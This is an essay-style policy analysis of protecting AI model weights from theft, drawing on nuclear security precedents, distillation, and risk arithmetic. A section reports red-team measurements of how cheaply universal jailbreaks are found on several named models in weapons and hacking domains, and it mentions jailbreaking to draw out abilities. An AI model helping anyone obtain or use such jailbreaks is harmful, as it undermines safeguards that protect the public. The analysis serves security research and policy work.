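American AI companies don't allow Chinese users, so a grey market has developed to get around the ban. According to Lawfare, middlemen forge identity documents, or travel to poor countries and recruit real people to pass the checks in person. "Transfer stations" then relay customers' questions to hide where they come from. The customers include professors, students and hobbyists as well as AI companies, so a request from somebody dangerous would be hard to pick out.

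A terrorist group couldn't run thousands of fake accounts and train a frontier model on the responses it collected. But Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the six companies the agencies named, publish their models' weights. If distillation improved Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, anyone who downloads those models benefits without stealing anything.

How much distillation contributed is uncertain. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it only "part of the reason" for Chinese models' rapid progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest hacking tasks. One plausible reason is that the closed models' safeguards kept the best examples out of their answers. If so, blocking dangerous requests from customers also slows the spread of dangerous abilities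 to open models, though the delay seems short, judging by GLM-5.3.

Anthropic argued in February that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. A White House memo in April accused the copiers of jailbreaking American models to draw out their abilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Restricting who can use a model doesn't fully prevent distillation, since one of the cases in Anthropic's September report involved a model of its Fable or Mythos class.

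Protecting the weights makes distillation slower and easier to detect. A company that had stolen the weights could generate as many training examples as its computers allowed, without safeguards or outside monitoring.

### What a jailbreak costs

A small group that wants help from a closed model today can look for a universal jailbreak. In July 2026, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI measured how hard these are to find. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from 67 known techniques and tried them on four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

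| Model | Found in 1,000 random attacks | Found in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs varied by more than a hundredfold, so the hardest model to jailbreak would cost at least $5,800, and possibly far more.

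Stealing weights is expensive compared with jailbreaking. RAND assumes a budget of up to $1 million for one operation by an organised criminal group, about 17,000 times the $58 it cost to jailbreak Grok 4.5. Running a stolen model the size of Kimi K3 on rented chips would also cost more than $58 an hour. Someone who only wants answers that Grok can give has no reason to steal its weights.

But the cheapest jailbreak may not give an attacker what he needs. The expert-guided attacks found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, although they had found ten on the previous version, so spending $58 doesn't get him reliable help with a virus. Timm and colleagues also left out more powerful but often more expensive methods that adjust each attack to the model's responses, so a patient attacker might succeed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol where their tests failed.

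They also point out that terrorists who are refused by one model can try others. A developer's safeguards and weight security, however good, therefore deny attackers only the abilities they can't get from a poorly defended rival.

Stolen accounts are a weaker substitute for weights. They hide the thief's identity and charge the usage to someone else, but the model's safeguards still apply, so the thief may also need a jailbreak.

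### What a thief would still gain

A developer can monitor how people use its service, but not how they use stolen weights. In testimony to the US Senate in April, the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) said that the leading American companies use several layers of monitoring and blocking, "with mixed success", and have to weigh this against making their products easy to use. Someone planning a biological attack would need help for weeks or months, which gives the company many chances to notice him and close the jailbreak he is using, whereas with stolen weights he could take as long as he liked.

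Unlike a stolen copy, a hosted model can also be switched off for all its users at once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

This is a good answer to people who say that jailbreaks make theft unnecessary, but not to people who say that open models do. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 is just as private and permanent as a stolen copy of Claude. When open models are available, the case for keeping closed weights from attackers has to depend on the closed model being better at something dangerous.

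For a few months after a new model is developed, stealing its weights is often the only way for attackers to get similar capability. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. A criminal gang with the weights could have been looking for the same flaws at the same time.

The case for protecting weights is much stronger when the developer hasn't released the model. Outsiders can't jailbreak or distil a model they can't use, and the published gaps between open and closed models don't include it. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models that reached the scores he compares at an earlier date. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before selling it, and an open model catches up four months after that, a thief who took the weights on the first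 day would be ten months ahead of the public. This applies to Anthropic's Model 2, which the company intends to keep for its own use.

### How many months denial buys

Suppose that a stolen model would be dangerous for D months, until defenders had caught up with it, and that an open model matches it after L months. Keeping the weights from weaker actors protects people only until the open model arrives, so it removes this share of the dangerous period:

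L / D (or all of it, if L is longer than D)

If defenders need two years and an open model arrives after six months, denial removes a quarter of the period.

The table applies this to an invented case of 50 reckless groups, each with a 0.3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. It assumes that all 50 would steal the model on its first day if they could, that all would switch to the open model when it appears, and that defenders need two years.

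| Months until an open model matches | Share of the dangerous period removed | Two-year risk if the groups can't steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 23% |
| 6 | 25% | 20% |
| 12 | 50% | 14% |
| 24 | 100% | 0% |

A three-month gap, roughly Raschka's figure, lowers the risk by only three percentage points, while a one-year gap nearly halves it. These numbers still overstate the benefit of partial security in one respect, because they don't account for the time a theft takes. RAND expects an organised criminal group to spend several months on an operation. If a gang needs three months after a model's release to steal it, and an open model matches it after four, stopping the theft delays the gang's access to similar capability by one month.

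These figures understate the benefit of protecting the weights if defenders use the delay well. Suppose defenders get the model first, as with Mythos Preview, and therefore need only one year to prepare instead of two. With a six-month gap, the groups would then have a dangerous model for six months, and the risk would be about 7 percent. If they had stolen it on the first day, the risk would be 14 percent.

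The gap between open and closed models also has to be measured for the specific ability that matters. If an open model's developer had filtered the training data well, the model could match a closed one on general tests within two months but never match it in biology. Keeping the closed model's weights from thieves would then protect people from biological attacks for the whole dangerous period but do almost nothing to prevent fraud.

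Once an open model arrives, many more than 50 groups can use it, so most of the remaining risk comes from its publication. For abilities that open models will soon have, a government might therefore prevent more harm by persuading developers not to publish those models than by helping one company guard its weights.

The gap between stolen weights and free alternatives could still grow. Interconnects expected China's open-weight developers to begin running short of money as early as late 2026, and the effect on their models to show three to nine months later. If those developers fell further behind or stopped publishing their weights, stolen weights would stay ahead for longer, and keeping them from criminals and terrorists would matter more than it does now.

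## Nuclear security against terrorists as a precedent

Governments have spent decades trying to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists while accepting that some states have them. Nine states together had about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026), but few people think this makes guarding uranium pointless.

The United States lost its most important nuclear secret to a top-tier state when Soviet spies in the wartime Manhattan Project passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet test, in 1949, used a close copy of it. Keeping bomb material from everyone else was still worthwhile, because a design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

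### Choosing which attackers to stop

Security at a nuclear site starts from a "design basis threat", the official description of the attackers the site must be able to defeat. It covers how many attackers there may be, what weapons and skills they have, and whether an insider is helping them. The government draws it up from intelligence and usually keeps the details secret. The operator then designs its defences to match and tests them in mock attacks. American nuclear power plants must undergo one at least every three years.

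A design basis threat also limits what the operator has to do. Under an American rule from 1967, the owner of a reactor does not have to build in protection against attack by "an enemy of the United States", such as a foreign government. The rule followed a dispute over whether a plant in Florida had to be able to withstand an attack from Cuba.

Anthropic similarly excludes state programmes that target it from the attackers it plans to defend against. But a company that draws up its own list can leave out inconvenient attackers, whereas a nuclear regulator imposes the list on a reactor's owner. The American armed forces also defend the country against the enemies that the owner may ignore, while no agency has a comparable duty to defend a developer's weights against China.

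The cost of security depends largely on which attackers a site must stop. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, points out that fairly simple and cheap upgrades are enough to stop one insider or a handful of lightly armed outsiders. Stopping a large, well-trained team, or several insiders working together, is expensive and complicated. Securing model weights becomes more expensive and complicated in a similar way between SL3 and SL4.

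### Matching protection to what a thief could do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the main international guidance, known as INFCIRC/225, under the title *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). It recommends a "graded approach", which *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, a set of training materials, defines as protection proportional to the potential consequences of a malicious act. For theft, the grade depends mostly on how useful the material would be for making a bomb:

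| Fresh material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 10–20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to under 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

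(The uranium figures count only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.)

Category III material needs an area with controlled access. Category II material also needs a fence and intruder detection, and Category I material belongs in an inner area inside that fence, where nobody should work alone.

Category I starts well below the amount needed for a weapon, which the IAEA puts at roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. This leaves a margin in case a thief steals from several places.

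AI companies also ask for more security as models become more dangerous, but a model's grade is much harder to determine. An inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but a developer has to infer from tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Several companies can no longer rule this out from their tests.

The IAEA's recommendations do not bind its members, and NTI's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025) notes that many national regulators follow their spirit but not their exact wording. Conditions on trade can make them more binding. An American regulation (reproduced by FindLaw) requires countries that receive nuclear exports to provide protection at least comparable to INFCIRC/225. A developer could similarly refuse to put its weights in any data centre that falls short of a published standard.

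Mitch and colleagues sketch a government scheme for AI that borrows from this approach. A regulator would assign each developer to a tier by risk, inspect its premises and have government testers try to break in. Unlike the American reactor rule, the scheme would also aim to protect against states.

### Fewer places to steal from

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across several new countries, and the people guarding them were often unpaid. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, got Congress to pay for help. By the end of 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent all the warheads on their territory back to Russia. Over two decades, the Nunn-Lugar programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. In a secret operation in 1994, the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for some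 24 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

American specialists helped Russia install fences, detectors and better systems for tracking nuclear material at its nuclear sites. The United States paid for this work, even though Russia was its main rival, because a theft by terrorists would have threatened both countries. Russia ended most of the joint work in 2014.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which followed Khan's confession, requires every state to give nuclear material "appropriate effective" protection. It doesn't define the phrase, so a government with quite weak security can still formally comply.

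In 2009, President Obama announced an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years (Bunn, 2009, *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*). More than 50 leaders met at four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) credits the summits with getting fifteen countries to eliminate their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material.

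The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in its first index, in January 2012. It counts 22 in its latest index, but Neakrase writes that only two countries have eliminated their material since 2016.

IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world still had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, enough for roughly 120,000 bombs. NTI (2026) found that Russia and the United States hold 79 percent of the weapons-usable material and that nuclear security had deteriorated dramatically in both. Stocks are growing in several other countries.

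### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

Bunn's model shows why reducing the number of poorly guarded sites can matter more than reducing the amount of nuclear material. Bunn assumed that a few terrorist groups make a limited number of attempts, mostly where they think they can succeed, whereas earlier models assumed that the risk of theft rose in proportion to the number of sites or the amount of material. Under Bunn's assumption, the risk depends mostly on how well the weakest sites are guarded, and a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is little riskier than one with enough for ten.

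He considers four ways for a group to get a bomb or the material for one. The first two columns of figures are his example values, and the last shows the effect of better security:

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Chance with better security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 12% |
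| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 5% |

A group that gets the material has a 40 percent chance of turning it into a working bomb, and then a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying each route's share of attempts by its chance of success gives 0.04, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.01, in the order of the table. The chance that an attempt leads to a nuclear attack is therefore:

s = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.01) × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

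Bunn supposes that two groups are capable of this and that each has a 30 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year, so the expected number of attempts, A, is 0.6 a year. The yearly risk is:

R = 1 − (1 − s)^A = 1 − 0.944^0.6 = 3.4 percent

Over ten years this comes to 29 percent. Better security roughly halves s, and Bunn assumes it also discourages a fifth of attempts. The ten-year risk then falls to 14 percent. He stresses that the true values are very uncertain and invites readers to substitute their own.

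Better security does not affect the state route. Bunn gives this route a low chance of success because a government would hand its most powerful weapon to people it can't control, and might be destroyed in retaliation if investigators traced the material. If security closed the other three routes completely and nothing else changed, the ten-year risk would be 1.7 percent. If the groups then redirected all their attempts to states, the risk would be about 8 percent.

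States might part with stolen weights more readily. Suppose that the chance of getting them from a state were 50 percent instead of 5, with Bunn's other numbers unchanged. The ten-year risk would then be 40 percent without better security and 24 percent with it. Guarding against theft would still prevent a good deal of the risk, but a large part would remain. (The numbers describe nuclear terrorism, so they show only how the model behaves.)

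### Pelindaba and Y-12

Nuclear sites have sometimes failed to stop even weak attackers. In November 2007, four armed men got through the electric fence at Pelindaba, a South African nuclear centre that stored enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs. They spent about 45 minutes inside and shot a man in the emergency control centre before escaping. Guards drove off a second group elsewhere on the perimeter the same night. The attackers did not reach the uranium, and nobody has publicly established who they were or what they wanted.

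In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences at Y-12, in Tennessee, and reached the outer wall of the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the wall and hammered at it before a guard arrived. They had set off alarms, but the guards were used to false alarms, and a security camera that could have shown them the intruders had been broken for months.

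Y-12 had fences, sensors, armed guards and one of the largest security budgets of any nuclear site. An AI developer could likewise have every control that SL3 requires and still lose its weights because staff had learned to ignore the alerts. But the activists didn't get inside the building, so the break-in didn't test Y-12's inner defences.

According to NTI (2026), insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, yet only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require staff to report suspicious behaviour. In 2014, somebody sabotaged a reactor at Doel, in Belgium, causing about €30 million in damage. A seven-year investigation confirmed that an insider was responsible but never found enough evidence to charge anyone. This record gives AI developers reason to be wary of leaving insiders out of their security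 standards.

### How much credit security deserves

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb. Brundage says that many people would love to destroy San Francisco or New York, and that good protection of nuclear weapons has stopped them.

The political scientist John Mueller thinks the danger was always small. He lists about twenty things a group would have to get right, from finding trustworthy helpers to making the bomb work. If the group had a 50% chance at each, it would succeed less than once in a million attempts. In Bunn's example, each attempt is more than 50,000 times as likely to succeed.

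Mueller's multiplication probably overstates the difficulty of the task. A group good enough to pass the first ten obstacles is more likely than most to pass the rest, and it can retry some steps. Some of his obstacles exist because of security. If three of the twenty are of this kind, removing them would raise the chance of success eightfold, but only to about one in 130,000.

The absence of a nuclear terrorist attack is only weak evidence against Bunn's estimate of a 29 percent risk per decade. If that estimate was right, the chance of two decades passing without an attack was about 50 percent. Someone who in 2006 thought Bunn's figure and a risk near zero were equally likely should, after twenty years without an attack, still give Bunn's figure about one chance in three.

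The evidence that security affects theft is stronger than the evidence that it has prevented a bombing. After Soviet controls broke down, workers stole weapons-usable material, and by 2005 the IAEA had documented eighteen seizures of such material that the governments concerned had confirmed. None of the cases Bunn knew of seemed to involve a real buyer, although thieves who had buyers may not have been caught.

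He also found it puzzling that terrorists were not known to have raided research reactors for their uranium, when some had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Security that weak can't explain the lack of known raids on those reactors. Mueller's view explains it quite well, though perhaps the groups didn't know which reactors held the right uranium or weren't ready to use it.

Reported thefts since then have mostly involved less dangerous material. Countries reported 4,626 incidents with nuclear and other radioactive material between 1993 and 2025, and the IAEA thinks 359 of them were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* notes that only 12 of the 290 such cases known by 2019 involved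 enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives a total of 730 thefts and attempted thefts of all kinds.

Nuclear security therefore probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. It may have been worth the money even if Mueller is nearly right. Bunn puts the cost of a nuclear attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1 percent risk over ten years is an expected loss of $40 billion.

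Mueller's argument is less reassuring about model weights, because far more people could use them. Ordinary criminals have no use for plutonium, but a ransomware gang could use a stolen model to attack its next victim.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear material has several properties that make denial easier and more lasting:

| | Nuclear material | Model weights | For weights, denial is |
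|---|---|---|---|
| After a theft | The owner has less, and a stocktake can reveal the loss | The owner's file is unchanged | Harder to verify |
| Making your own | Requires an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a reprocessing plant | A free model may be nearly as good within months | Shorter-lived |
| Passing it on | The giver has less left | The giver keeps a perfect copy | Easier to undo |
| Everyday use | Most of it sits in storage or in weapons | Many machines run the model for customers | Harder to maintain |
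| Carrying it away | A bomb's worth fits in a briefcase | The file fits on a pocket drive | About as hard |
| Using it | The thief must build and deliver a bomb | The thief can rent machines, but may need other skills and materials | More important against hackers |

Brundage points out that planners have to keep nuclear weapons ready for use at any moment, and that governments have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years making them both available and secure. He is answering the objection that these weapons are easy to guard because nobody uses them all the time. His reply shows that something can be secured and still be usable. But commercial models are in constant use, answering millions of questions a day, whereas a missile can stay in its silo and still be ready to launch.

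A plant that processes plutonium would be a closer comparison, because its staff handle the material every day. Bunn warns that a large flow of material makes it easier for an insider to take a little at a time without anyone noticing. An insider at an AI developer could copy weights slowly in the same way, and an inventory would not reveal the theft because copying leaves the original in place.

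Brundage also acknowledges that AI companies can't adopt nuclear methods unchanged. Requiring everyone at a frontier developer to have a security clearance would exclude many foreign researchers whom American companies depend on, and AI research requires more discussion and wider access than maintaining an old weapon does.

Model weights are in some ways easier to protect than plutonium. A developer can limit how fast data leaves a building, whereas a thief who reaches a plutonium store can carry off enough for a bomb at once. The developer also has to protect a particular model only until a freely available one matches it or defenders are ready for it. Guards can't wait for plutonium-239 to become safe, because its half-life is 24,000 years.

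In some ways, the advanced chips that run AI models are more like uranium than the weights are, because they are scarce and countable, and very few companies can make them. Brundage likewise considers computing hardware relatively easy to govern. Chip controls could stop a mid-tier state from running thousands of copies of a stolen model, but they would do much less against a terrorist group that needs only one. Sixteen rented H200s are enough to run a model the size of Kimi K3, so controls strict enough to stop that group would have to cover even small rentals.
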